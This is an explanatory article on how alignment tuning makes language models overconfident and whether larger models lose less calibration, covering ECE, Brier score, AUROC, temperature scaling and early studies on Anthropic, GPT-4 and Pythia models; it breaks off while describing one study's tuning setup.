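# Model size and the calibration lost in alignment tuning

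## What calibration loss is and how it is compared across model sizes

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. When the text is a question, those probabilities show how confident the model is in its answer. A model can also state its confidence in words. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the answers are right. For example, a calibrated model is correct on 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence. If confidence tracks correctness, a user can pass the low-confidence answers to an expert and rely on the rest.

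Language models often become overconfident during the training that turns them into assistants. It is hard to tell whether larger models lose more or less calibration in that step than smaller ones, partly because larger models answer more questions correctly, and higher accuracy by itself lowers the usual measure of calibration error.

### Base and aligned models

A base model is a language model after pre-training, the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. An aligned model is the same model after further training that makes it follow instructions and give the kind of answer people prefer. Developers also call it a chat or instruct model. The further training does not change the model's size, which researchers count in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network).

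Most alignment tuning uses three methods, often in combination. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes instruction tuning as continued training on pairs of an instruction and a suitable response. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's rankings of alternative responses. A second model, the reward model, is trained to predict those rankings, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model, so that the preferred response in each pair becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) classes both RLHF and DPO as ways of aligning a model to preferences.

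There is reason to expect RLHF to harm calibration. Pre-training pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) note in *Just Ask for Calibration* that RLHF instead encourages the model to put its probability on the most preferred answers, regardless of the relative frequency of the alternatives.

### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave a formal definition that later work on language models took over. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the right answer and $\hat{P}$ for the model's confidence. Calibration is perfect if

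$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

An overconfident model is right less often than its confidence implies, and an underconfident model is right more often. For example, a model is overconfident if fewer than 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Calibration is separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

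No test set holds enough answers at every exact level of confidence to check the equation point by point. The usual substitute is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

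Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the number of answers in all.

Suppose a base model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers at 60% confidence, of which 30 are right, and 50 at 90%, of which 45 are right. Confidence equals accuracy in both bins, so the ECE is 0. Suppose tuning then leaves the answers unchanged but raises the two confidence levels to 80% and 100%. The gaps are now 0.20 and 0.10, and each bin holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15. Calibration loss is the ECE of the aligned model minus the ECE of its base model on the same questions, here 0.15 − 0 = 0.15. A negative value means that tuning improved calibration.

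The Brier score, one of two other measures often reported beside the ECE, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example it rises from 0.165 to 0.190. Most of the 0.190 was there before tuning, when calibration was perfect, because an answer at 60% confidence adds to the score whether it is right or wrong. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) points out that scores of this kind do not measure calibration directly. But they are harder to game than the ECE. A model can bring its ECE to zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, which is 75% in the example. Its Brier score would then be 0.1875, worse than the base model's 0.165 and slightly better than the tuned model's 0.190.

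AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so guessing would score 0.5. In the example, it is 0.70 both before and after tuning, because tuning changed the confidence levels but not their order. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes relative confidence, which only has to rank answers, from absolute confidence, which has to match real frequencies. AUROC measures only relative confidence, so a study that reported it alone could miss a large calibration loss.

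Two studies that both report ECE may have computed different things. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, put an equal number of answers in each bin, and Tian and colleagues square the gaps. Researchers also differ on which confidences to count. For multiple-choice questions, Kadavath and colleagues count only the option the model finds most likely, whereas Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, describe entering the probabilities of all four. That choice can halve the result. If a model puts all its probability on one letter and is wrong on 40% of the questions, its ECE is 0.40 when only the chosen letter counts and 0.20 when all four do, because the many options at 0% confidence have small gaps. The choice matters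 little within one study, provided that the base and aligned models go through the same calculation. But a calibration loss of 0.10 in one study and 0.20 in another may be the same loss computed in different ways.

### Three ways to read confidence

All of these measures need a number for the model's confidence, and researchers obtain it in three main ways.

Option probability applies to multiple-choice questions. The prompt shows the question with its lettered options, and the researcher records the probability the model gives each letter as the next token. Kadavath and colleagues stress that the model has to see the options first. Without them, the probability of one answer is split among "Washington", "George Washington" and every other wording, so no single figure represents it.

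Researchers measure asked confidence by asking the model a further question. In one version, they show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and take the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. In others, the model writes a percentage or picks a phrase that the researcher must convert into a number. Tian and colleagues took the values of phrases such as "Almost certain" from a survey of 123 people, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues spaced seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", evenly between 0 and 1. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that a stated confidence depends on both having a usable internal sense of uncertainty and putting it accurately into words. This complicates comparisons with base models, which have not been trained to follow such requests.

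Sampling agreement measures confidence by asking a model the same question repeatedly and taking the share of samples that give the most common answer. If seven of ten samples name Paris, the confidence in Paris is 70%. *Mirror-Consistency* (2024) describes this share as the most common sampling-based score. Counting free-form answers requires deciding which ones agree, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use a second language model to reduce each sample to a short answer before counting. The method underestimates confidence when a question has several right answers, a problem that *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) tries to fix. For example, a model asked for a prime number below 20 could spread its samples over eight correct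 answers and appear to be guessing.

Sampling agreement and option probability are closely related. If the sampling follows the model's probabilities, the share of samples that answer "B" approaches the probability of "B" as the number of samples grows. Tian and colleagues rely on this, with ten samples per question, because token probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models. Asked confidence has no such link to the other two measures. A model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its asked confidence is not, or the reverse, so a trend with size in one measure may not hold in another.

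### What "larger models lose less" can mean

The claim that larger models lose less calibration can mean three things, even when confidence is measured the same way and the ECE is calculated with the same formula. It can mean that the calibration loss, which is the aligned model's ECE minus the base model's, is smaller for larger models. It can mean that the aligned model's ECE is a smaller multiple of the base model's. Or it can mean that the aligned model's ECE is a smaller fraction of the error-rate ceiling. This ceiling is the share of questions the model gets wrong, which the ECE cannot exceed if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. Two invented models show how these meanings can conflict.

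| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions wrong after tuning | 50% | 20% |
| ECE of base model | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| ECE of aligned model | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Difference (calibration loss) | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Ratio of aligned to base ECE | 5 | 8 |
| Share of the ceiling | 50% | 80% |

The large model lost less calibration as measured by the difference, but it did worse on the ratio and the share of the ceiling. Small changes in ECE can also reverse how a measure ranks the two models. If the large base model's ECE had been 0.04, its ratio would have been 4, below the small model's 5, but its share of the ceiling would still have been 80%.

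The ratio is the least trustworthy of the three measures because it divides by the base model's ECE, which is close to zero. Chance alone keeps a measured ECE above zero. In a bin of 100 answers at 80% confidence, a perfectly calibrated model's accuracy differs from 80% by about three percentage points on average. Much of the gap between a base ECE of 0.02 and one of 0.04 may therefore be noise, but the higher value halves the ratio. Of the other two measures, the difference shows how much further confidence is from accuracy after tuning. The share of the ceiling is better suited to comparing model sizes because it accounts for the large model having fewer wrong answers to be overconfident about.

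### What a fair test needs

To isolate the effect of size, a comparison should use models from one family, with the same architecture and pre-training data. An 8-billion-parameter model from one developer and a 70-billion-parameter model from another differ in much more than size.

Each size also needs both a base and an aligned version, because the aligned model alone shows only the final level of error, not how much calibration was lost. Zhu and colleagues varied size among base models but did their alignment training on a single 7-billion-parameter model, so their design cannot compare losses across sizes. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) is more suitable because it pairs base and instruct versions of Gemma 3 at four sizes from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and of Qwen2.5 at three sizes from 1.5 to 7 billion.

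The tuning recipe (the data, method and amount of training) should be the same at every size, but a developer may tune its small models differently from its large ones.

The prompt is easier to control, but comparing base and aligned models in their usual formats changes both the training and the prompt. Aligned models normally receive their input in a chat template, the markup that separates the user's turns from the assistant's, and base models normally do not. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separate the two changes by testing the base model without the template and the aligned model both with and without it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, isolate the prompt further by holding each answer fixed and changing only the text before it, because the probability of an answer's tokens depends on that text.

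Finally, the comparison should use the same questions for every model. Models get more answers wrong on a harder set, which leaves more room for overconfidence even if the tuning had the same effect.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed developers' public reports and model cards for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and found no calibration figures in any of them. Few independent studies meet all of the conditions. Some align a model at only one size, and some test chat models without their base models. Studies that cover both versions at several sizes mostly use the developers' released models, whose tuning recipes may differ.

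## Why higher accuracy by itself lowers calibration error

A model that answers 90% of questions correctly cannot be overconfident by more than ten percentage points on average, because confidence stops at 100%. Larger models usually answer more questions correctly, so they have less room for overconfidence, however they are tuned. A smaller calibration loss in a large model may therefore result only from its higher accuracy.

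### The error-rate ceiling

The limit follows from the formula for the ECE. In an overconfident bin, average confidence is higher than accuracy, so the gap is already positive and taking its absolute value changes nothing. If every bin is overconfident, the absolute values can all go:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr) = \bar{c} - a$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the model's average confidence over all its answers and $a$ is its overall accuracy. Since $\bar{c}$ cannot exceed 1,

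$$\text{ECE} \le 1 - a.$$

The right-hand side, the share of questions the model gets wrong, is the error-rate ceiling. A model reaches it only by giving every answer 100% confidence. If the base model was perfectly calibrated, the ceiling also limits the calibration loss to 0.40 for an aligned model that gets 40% of the questions wrong, and to 0.10 for one that gets 10% wrong. Because tuning can also change accuracy, the ceiling depends on the aligned model's error rate rather than the base model's.

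If two hypothetical models are always 98% confident, and one answers 60% of the questions correctly and the other 80%, their ECEs are 0.98 − 0.60 = 0.38 and 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18. The difference of 0.20 comes entirely from accuracy, because both models report the same confidence on every question. For the same reason, neither model's confidence can be used to tell which of its answers are wrong.

The same thing happens when confidence varies from answer to answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider two models whose confidence has the same distribution on right answers, with mean $\mu_1$, and the same distribution on wrong answers, with mean $\mu_0$. Only their accuracy differs. Average confidence is then $a\mu_1 + (1-a)\mu_0$, and if every bin is overconfident,

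$$\text{ECE} = (1-a)\,\mu_0 - a\,(1-\mu_1).$$

The first term is the model's confidence in its wrong answers, and the second is its doubt about its right ones. As accuracy rises, the first shrinks and the second grows, so the ECE falls. With 95% average confidence on right answers and 80% on wrong ones, each extra percentage point of accuracy lowers the ECE by 0.0085. Yang and colleagues show that the Brier score also changes linearly with accuracy under this assumption, and that it falls as long as confidence in right answers is closer to 100% than confidence in wrong answers is to 0%. They present the assumption as a limiting case, since real models differ in more than accuracy. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019) had already proved in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, without assuming overconfidence, that the ECE is never smaller than the absolute difference between the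 two terms.

Real models fit this pattern only loosely. Yang and colleagues compared eight pairs of model configurations on five benchmarks. Three pairs differed in size and five in how much the model reasoned before answering. The larger a configuration's advantage in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other's, with a correlation of −0.67 over the 40 comparisons. But Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, found no significant correlation between accuracy and ECE across 14 chat models (r = −0.21, p = 0.47). On proof tasks, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that accuracy and ECE tend to improve together but are far from perfectly correlated. In the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied, calibration got worse as the error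 rate fell. Higher accuracy lowers ECE when confidence stays the same, but a rise in confidence can cancel or outweigh that improvement.

The ceiling also fails for underconfident models. A model that is right 95% of the time at 70% confidence has an ECE of 0.25, five times its error rate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found models overconfident on logical reasoning and hallucination detection, but consistently underconfident on SciQ and SAT-EN, two question sets on which they excelled. The ECE alone can't distinguish the two cases because it ignores the direction of the gaps, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out. *V-ECE* (2026) estimates an overconfident and an underconfident part that add up to the whole error. In a binned ECE, the overconfident part always stays within the ceiling, because no overconfident bin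 can add more to the ECE than its wrong answers add to the error rate. When Nakkiran and colleagues plot calibration error against the ceiling, they likewise draw the ceiling only for overconfident configurations.

### Why equal tuning need not give equal loss

The example of two models at 98% confidence is simple because tuning has brought both to the same level. Tuning might instead stretch each model's earlier confidence, and the natural scale for measuring this is log-odds. An answer at 60% confidence has odds of 3 to 2, or 1.5, so its log-odds are the logarithm of 1.5. Log-odds are zero at 50% confidence and grow without limit as confidence approaches 100%.

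Suppose four perfectly calibrated base models answer questions with two options. The first is 60% confident in every answer, and the others are 70%, 80% and 90% confident. Tuning then triples the log-odds of every answer, which cubes the odds. Odds of 3 to 2 become 27 to 8, so 60% confidence becomes about 77%. Each model still prefers the same option on every question, so its accuracy doesn't change. The models are invented, and the results below are calculated rather than measured.

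| Accuracy (and confidence before tuning) | Confidence after tuning | Calibration loss | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 0.17 | 43% |
| 70% | 93% | 0.23 | 76% |
| 80% | 98% | 0.18 | 92% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.10 | 99% |

The four models went through identical tuning, but their calibration loss rises with accuracy to a peak near 70% and then falls. Near 50% accuracy, log-odds are so small that tripling them barely changes confidence, and near 100%, confidence has no room left to rise. A large model would therefore lose more calibration than a small one if their accuracies were 70% and 60%, but less if they were 90% and 70%. A study could find either trend with size, depending on how hard its questions were for the models it compared.

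Matching the models on accuracy would not solve this, because the same change in log-odds can add different amounts of calibration error to equally accurate models. For example, one base model might give every answer at 75% confidence, while another gives half its answers at 60% and half at 90%. If both are calibrated, both are 75% accurate. Tripling the log-odds of their confidence raises calibration error from 0 to 0.21 for the first model and to 0.14 for the second.

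### Share of the ceiling, temperature and slope

One correction is to divide the aligned model's ECE by its error rate. For a model that is overconfident in every bin, this share of the ceiling has a simple meaning:

$$\frac{\bar{c} - a}{1 - a} = 1 - \frac{1 - \bar{c}}{1 - a}$$

The fraction on the right compares the number of errors implied by the model's confidence with the number it makes. A model that is always 98% confident should make 2 errors in 100 answers. If it makes 40, that is 38 more than its confidence implies, or 95% of its errors. If it makes 20, the share is 90%. The shares for the two models at 98% are therefore nearly equal, which fits the intuition that they behave alike.

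The share does much worse when tuning stretches log-odds. In the table, it climbs from 43% to 99% although the tuning never changes, so a large model with a higher share than a small one may have had the same tuning. The share can therefore replace a bias in favour of accurate models with a bias against them. It is also unreliable when a model makes few errors. A model that is 99.5% confident on average and gets 10 of 500 questions wrong has a share of 75%, but if 3 of those 10 errors are mistakes in the answer key, the true share is 64%. The share has no useful meaning for underconfident models. These limits matter for the shares of real models such as Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

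A second option is to measure how much the model's confidence must be weakened to restore calibration. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended as a simple repair, divides the scores behind the model's probabilities by a single number, the temperature $T$. Researchers choose the $T$ that makes the right answers most probable on a held-out set of labelled questions. A value above 1 means that the model was too confident. With two options, temperature scaling divides the log-odds by $T$, so the four models in the table all need a temperature of 3. The equal temperatures show that the models were tuned equally, which was not visible in either the calibration loss or the share of the ceiling.

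The temperature correction, however, gives a very different result for the models at 98% confidence. On two-option questions, the model with 60% accuracy would need a temperature of about 9.6 and the one with 80% accuracy about 2.8. By this measure, tuning distorted the less accurate model more than three times as much. The two corrections give different results because they use different definitions of an equal effect of tuning on two models. The share of the ceiling fits tuning that pushes all confidence towards one high level, while temperature fits tuning that multiplies the base model's log-odds. Finding out which definition is closer to the truth requires the confidence of both the base and aligned versions on the same questions.

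Work on image classifiers supports accounting for temperature. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) argue that average over- or underconfidence can hide other differences between models. Before temperature scaling, several of their model families overlapped in accuracy and calibration. Afterwards, the families separated, and within most of them larger models had higher calibration error. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers should compare models' log-likelihood, another score for predicted probabilities, only at each model's best temperature. Comparing at other temperatures, they argue, can produce an arbitrary ranking.

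However, both groups compare models after temperature scaling, which may remove most of the damage from alignment tuning. The useful figure here is the aligned model's fitted temperature divided by the base model's. Temperature scaling also doesn't remove the influence of accuracy from every score. Ashukha and colleagues found that log-likelihood correlated with accuracy at above 0.86 before temperature scaling and above 0.95 after it.

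A single temperature can also fail to correct miscalibration that runs in both directions. For example, a model might give half its answers at 80% confidence and get 60% of them right, and give the other half at 85% confidence and get 95% of them right. Its ECE is 0.15. The best-fitting temperature is only about 1.2, and the ECE afterwards is still 0.15. Temperature scaling also can't adjust answers at exactly 100% confidence, because their log-odds are infinite. Such answers are common when confidence is measured by sampling agreement, where ten matching samples out of ten count as certainty, and a model asked for a percentage can also reply "100".

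The calibration slope relaxes the assumption that one number is enough. It comes from fitting a curve that predicts whether an answer is right from the log-odds of its confidence:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha \ell + \beta)}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-odds, $\alpha$ is the slope and $\beta$ is an offset. A calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an offset of 0. If tuning triples the log-odds of a calibrated model, the slope falls to one third. The curve has the same form as Platt scaling, an older method for converting a classifier's scores into probabilities. Wenger and colleagues note that this form is justified if the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same variance, a condition that language models may not meet.

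A study that reports only the slope can miss overconfidence. With a slope of 1 and an offset of −1, answers at 80% confidence are right only about 60% of the time. Fitting a slope also requires a range of confidence levels. The slope is undefined for the two models at 98%, because infinitely many pairs of slope and offset fit a single point equally well.

### Matching answers or questions

A researcher can try to compare models at the same accuracy instead of adjusting the score. Yang and colleagues do this in two main ways. In the first, they keep all of the more accurate model's answers but weight its wrong answers more and its right answers less, until its weighted accuracy equals the other model's. In the second, they keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. In a further comparison, both models judge a shared pool of candidate answers, which tests how well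 they assess answers in general rather than their confidence in their own.

These adjustments often change which model looks better. When Qwen2.5 models stated their confidence as a number on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, the 7-billion-parameter model had 41.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.328, while the 72-billion-parameter model had 71.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.206. When Yang and colleagues reweighted the larger model's answers to match the smaller model's 41.4% accuracy, the larger model's ECE rose to 0.400. On questions that the models got both right or both wrong, their ECEs were almost equal, at 0.270 and 0.276. Across pairs of models that differed in size, the ranking reversed in 0% to 53% of comparisons, depending on the score, the adjustment and how confidence was read.

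Sampling noise explains some of the reversals. When the reasoning pairs are included, 265 of 720 comparisons reversed, but only 122 reversals persisted in at least 95% of random resamples of the questions. The size results for GPT-OSS are also hard to use. In the detailed results, its 20- and 120-billion-parameter models each have the same reweighted figures in the size comparison as in the comparison of high and low reasoning effort, although matching to a different partner should have changed them.

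A more basic objection is that both adjustments sort answers by whether they turned out right, which can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. The calibrated, 75% accurate model that gives half its answers at 60% confidence and half at 90% again serves as an example. To match a model with 50% accuracy, each right answer gets a weight of two thirds and each wrong answer a weight of 2. Accuracy then drops to 33% among the answers at 60% confidence and to 75% among those at 90%. The reweighted ECE is 0.22, although the model is calibrated. Yang and colleagues state the assumption behind this result, which is that confidence on right answers and confidence on wrong answers each stay comparable when accuracy changes. This assumption fails for a calibrated model, because its confidence would fall on harder questions. The reweighting therefore shows that raw rankings are unstable,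 but a reversed ranking does not prove that the larger model is worse calibrated.

Keeping only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong has a similar flaw. Suppose a large model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly at 80% confidence, and a small one answers 60 correctly at 60% confidence, so both are calibrated. Suppose also that the large model is right on every question the small one gets right. Then both are right on 60 questions and both are wrong on 20, so each has 75% accuracy on those 80 questions. The ECE on this subset is 0.05 for the large model and 0.15 for the small one.

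Choosing questions by difficulty before looking at the answers avoids this problem. A researcher could use a separate set of responses to find questions that are as hard for the large model as another set is for the small one. The two models would then answer different questions, and calibration depends on the questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that overconfidence varied between question sets, and that models' reported confidence changed too little with difficulty. The harder questions chosen for the large model could also differ in subject or wording. Equal average accuracy also does not guarantee the same response to tuning, as the two 75% accurate models above showed, so the researcher would have to match the whole spread of the base models' confidence.

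### The Brier score and AUROC

The Brier score allows a tidier separation, at least on paper. When all the answers in a bin share one confidence level, the score splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}(c_m - a_m)^2 - \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}(a_m - a)^2 + a(1-a)$$

The confidence and accuracy in bin $m$ are $c_m$ and $a_m$. The first part measures miscalibration. The second measures how well the confidence levels separate questions the model tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong, and the third depends only on overall accuracy. For the same model, the parts are 0, 0.0225 and 0.1875. If tuning raises the two confidence levels to 80% and 100%, only the first part changes, to 0.025, so the whole rise in the Brier score comes from miscalibration.

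The calibration part of the decomposition still depends on accuracy, however. For the two models at 98% confidence, it is 0.144 at 60% accuracy and 0.032 at 80%. These differ by a factor of about 4.5, compared with about 2.1 for the ECE, because the decomposition squares the gaps. The decomposition removes accuracy from the rest of the score, but the ceiling remains.

AUROC has the opposite weakness. It measures only how well confidence ranks answers, so tripling every log-odds leaves it unchanged. Researchers also disagree about whether it can fairly compare models of different accuracy. Ashukha and colleagues say it cannot, because each model makes different mistakes and so faces a different problem of telling right answers from wrong. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation and Its Application* (2019) raises the same objection and proposes the area under the risk-coverage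 curve, which tracks the error rate as a model answers more of the questions. That measure combines accuracy with the quality of confidence by design, so it cannot separate them. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) defends AUROC with evidence from 523 image classifiers, among which its rank correlation with accuracy was only 0.03. This defence does not carry over to chat models. Across 14 of them, Plaut and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and the AUROC of the models' option probabilities. That may reflect a real improvement in more capable models, but a higher AUROC in a larger model does not show whether tuning raised its confidence too far.

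### When the absolute error is what matters

A practical objection to all these corrections is that someone who relies on a model's confidence is better off with a smaller absolute error, whatever its cause. A user who takes 98% at face value expects 2 wrong answers in 100. The less accurate of the two invented models gives 38 more wrong answers than that, and the other gives 18 more. This difference matters to the user even if the two models are equally overconfident in some deeper sense.

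The same holds for users who set a confidence threshold, because the absolute gap adds to the risk they accepted. Plaut and colleagues note that if a calibrated model answers only when its confidence is above 95%, at most 5% of its answers will be wrong. If the model is overconfident by ten points on those answers, the limit rises to 15%. Minderer and colleagues found that larger image models were slightly worse calibrated on familiar data, but judged that the gain in accuracy outweighed this.

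For choosing between two finished models, ECE without a correction for accuracy is the better guide, if measured on questions like the user's own. But it doesn't show a developer whether tuning harms calibration less in larger models, because part of their lower ECE may come from accuracy the base model already had. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high.

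The user also benefits only while accuracy stays high. If the better of the two hypothetical models is given harder questions, its accuracy might drop from 80% to 60% while its confidence stays at 98%. Its ECE would then rise from 0.18 to 0.38, the same as the weaker model's on the original questions.

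## Early studies that aligned a model at only one size

In 2022 and 2023, three research groups published evidence that alignment tuning damages calibration, and two of them also found that larger base models are better calibrated. None reported the damage at more than one model size, so their results cannot show whether it grows or shrinks with size.

### Anthropic's base models and a brief RLHF test

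Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, tested four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They measured option probability on every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests, and on several other question sets, including MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects. The larger models had a lower ECE in almost all cases. Adding five solved examples to the prompt lowered it further.

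These results depended on the format of the questions. Calibration was worse when the models had to write out an answer instead of choosing its letter. It also got worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the 52-billion-parameter model chose too rarely.

Accuracy also rose with size, so it could explain the better calibration. Kadavath and colleagues saw no obvious causal connection between the two. They plotted ECE against accuracy for all the BIG-Bench tasks, with accuracy rescaled so that guessing counted as 0 and a perfect score as 1, and found no noticeable correlation.

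That plot compares tasks, not model sizes, and a well-calibrated model should show no correlation between accuracy and ECE across tasks. A model that is 55% confident and 55% accurate on a hard task, and 90% confident and 90% accurate on an easy one, can have an ECE of zero on both. An aligned model that stayed 98% confident on both would have a much higher ECE on the hard task. The lack of correlation among base models therefore doesn't rule out that accuracy strongly affects the ECE of aligned models.

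Low accuracy can also make calibration look good. In another experiment, Kadavath and colleagues asked each model to judge whether its own answers were true. The smaller models got almost every question wrong in arithmetic, grade-school mathematics and programming. The researchers note that these models were well calibrated only because they rated nearly all their answers as false.

The RLHF test takes up one paragraph and one figure. Kadavath and colleagues describe it as a quick experiment on a model trained from the study's base models to be helpful and harmless. They do not state how many parameters the tuned model had. Its calibration looked very poor at first, which did not surprise them because RLHF concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the calibration on three evaluations.

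On a question with two options, this temperature turns 97% confidence into 80%. If the base model needed no correction, RLHF had multiplied its log-odds by about 2.5, close to the tripling in the invented example above. The same temperature worked on all three evaluations, which suggests that RLHF did much of the damage by inflating log-odds uniformly. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

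Fitting a temperature for the RLHF version of each of the four models would have nearly answered the question about size. Kadavath and colleagues did fine-tune models of several sizes, but to predict whether they could answer a given question. On trivia questions like those used in this training, the larger models were again better calibrated. But this training rewarded accurate confidence directly, because its target was whether the model's sampled answers were right. RLHF has no such target, so the result provides little evidence about how calibration loss from RLHF varies with size.

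### GPT-4 before and after tuning

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives calibration figures for a much more capable model. On a subset of MMLU, the base model had an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, which included reinforcement learning, the ECE rose to 0.074, a calibration loss of 0.067.

A drop in accuracy probably does not explain the loss of calibration. OpenAI found that the base and tuned models did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions in a range of exams. If that was also true of the MMLU subset, tuning changed GPT-4's confidence in its answers without making it wrong more often.

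A loss of 0.067 may be large for a model as accurate as GPT-4, because a model that makes few errors has little room to be overconfident. The base model answered 86.4% of the questions in the full MMLU correctly. At that accuracy, overconfidence could produce an ECE of at most 0.136 if only the chosen letter counts, or half that, 0.068, if the ECE includes the probabilities of all four letters, as OpenAI's plots do. The tuned model's ECE of 0.074 would be 54% of the first ceiling and slightly above the second. An ECE above the ceiling would suggest that the tuned model was less accurate on the subset than the base model was on the full benchmark. OpenAI did not report the tuned model's accuracy on the subset, so the true share of the ceiling is uncertain, but it could well be more than half.

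The report does not give ECEs for both the base and tuned versions of a smaller model. OpenAI compared base and tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but published only their accuracy. Even a calibration result for GPT-3.5 would have been weak evidence about the effect of size, because the two models belong to different generations.

### Eight sizes of Pythia and one of LLaMA

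Of the three studies, the one by Zhu and colleagues examines the size of base models most carefully. They used Pythia, an open suite of models made for research, at eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight were trained on the same text in the same order, so differences in training data cannot explain differences between them.

Zhu and colleagues gave the models three tasks. In the first, next-token prediction, a model predicted the token at a random position in a passage. The second, fact generation, was similar, but the token was always the first one of a named entity in a Wikipedia text. The third was MMLU, with five solved examples in each prompt.

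Size made little difference to calibration on next-token prediction, where every model had an ECE below 0.1. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because the models were pre-trained on the same task. On fact generation, larger models were clearly better calibrated, but they were also more accurate, so the gain in calibration cannot be separated from the gain in accuracy.

The MMLU result can separate them. All eight models scored only slightly better than chance, which is 25% on questions with four options, yet their ECE fell steadily as size increased. Accuracy was almost constant, which kept the error-rate ceiling at about 0.75 for every model, so ECE fell because confidence fell, not because accuracy rose. For example, a model that is right 25% of the time and overconfident throughout has an ECE of 0.20 if its average confidence is 45%, and 0.05 if its average confidence is 30%.

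Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models may be more aware of their own limits, but even guessing could also explain the result. A model that ignored the questions and gave each letter a probability of 25% would be right about a quarter of the time and almost perfectly calibrated. The larger models may have moved towards such guessing, perhaps because they had less of a preference for particular letters. That would be a real improvement in calibration, but it would not show how well calibrated they are on questions they can answer, which matter most for a useful assistant.

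More pre-training had a similar effect to greater size. Zhu and colleagues tested versions of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model saved at different points in training. On MMLU, accuracy barely changed while calibration improved, except that ECE rose at the last step. On next-token prediction, ECE levelled off early while accuracy kept rising. Calibration and accuracy can therefore change separately even when size is fixed.

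For alignment, Zhu and colleagues switched to a single 7-billion-parameter model, LLaMA-7B. They first tuned it on instructions from either Alpaca, which contains instructions and responses generated by an OpenAI model, or OpenAssistant, which contains conversations written by volunteers. They cut the datasets to the same size when comparing them, and trained for three passes through the data.

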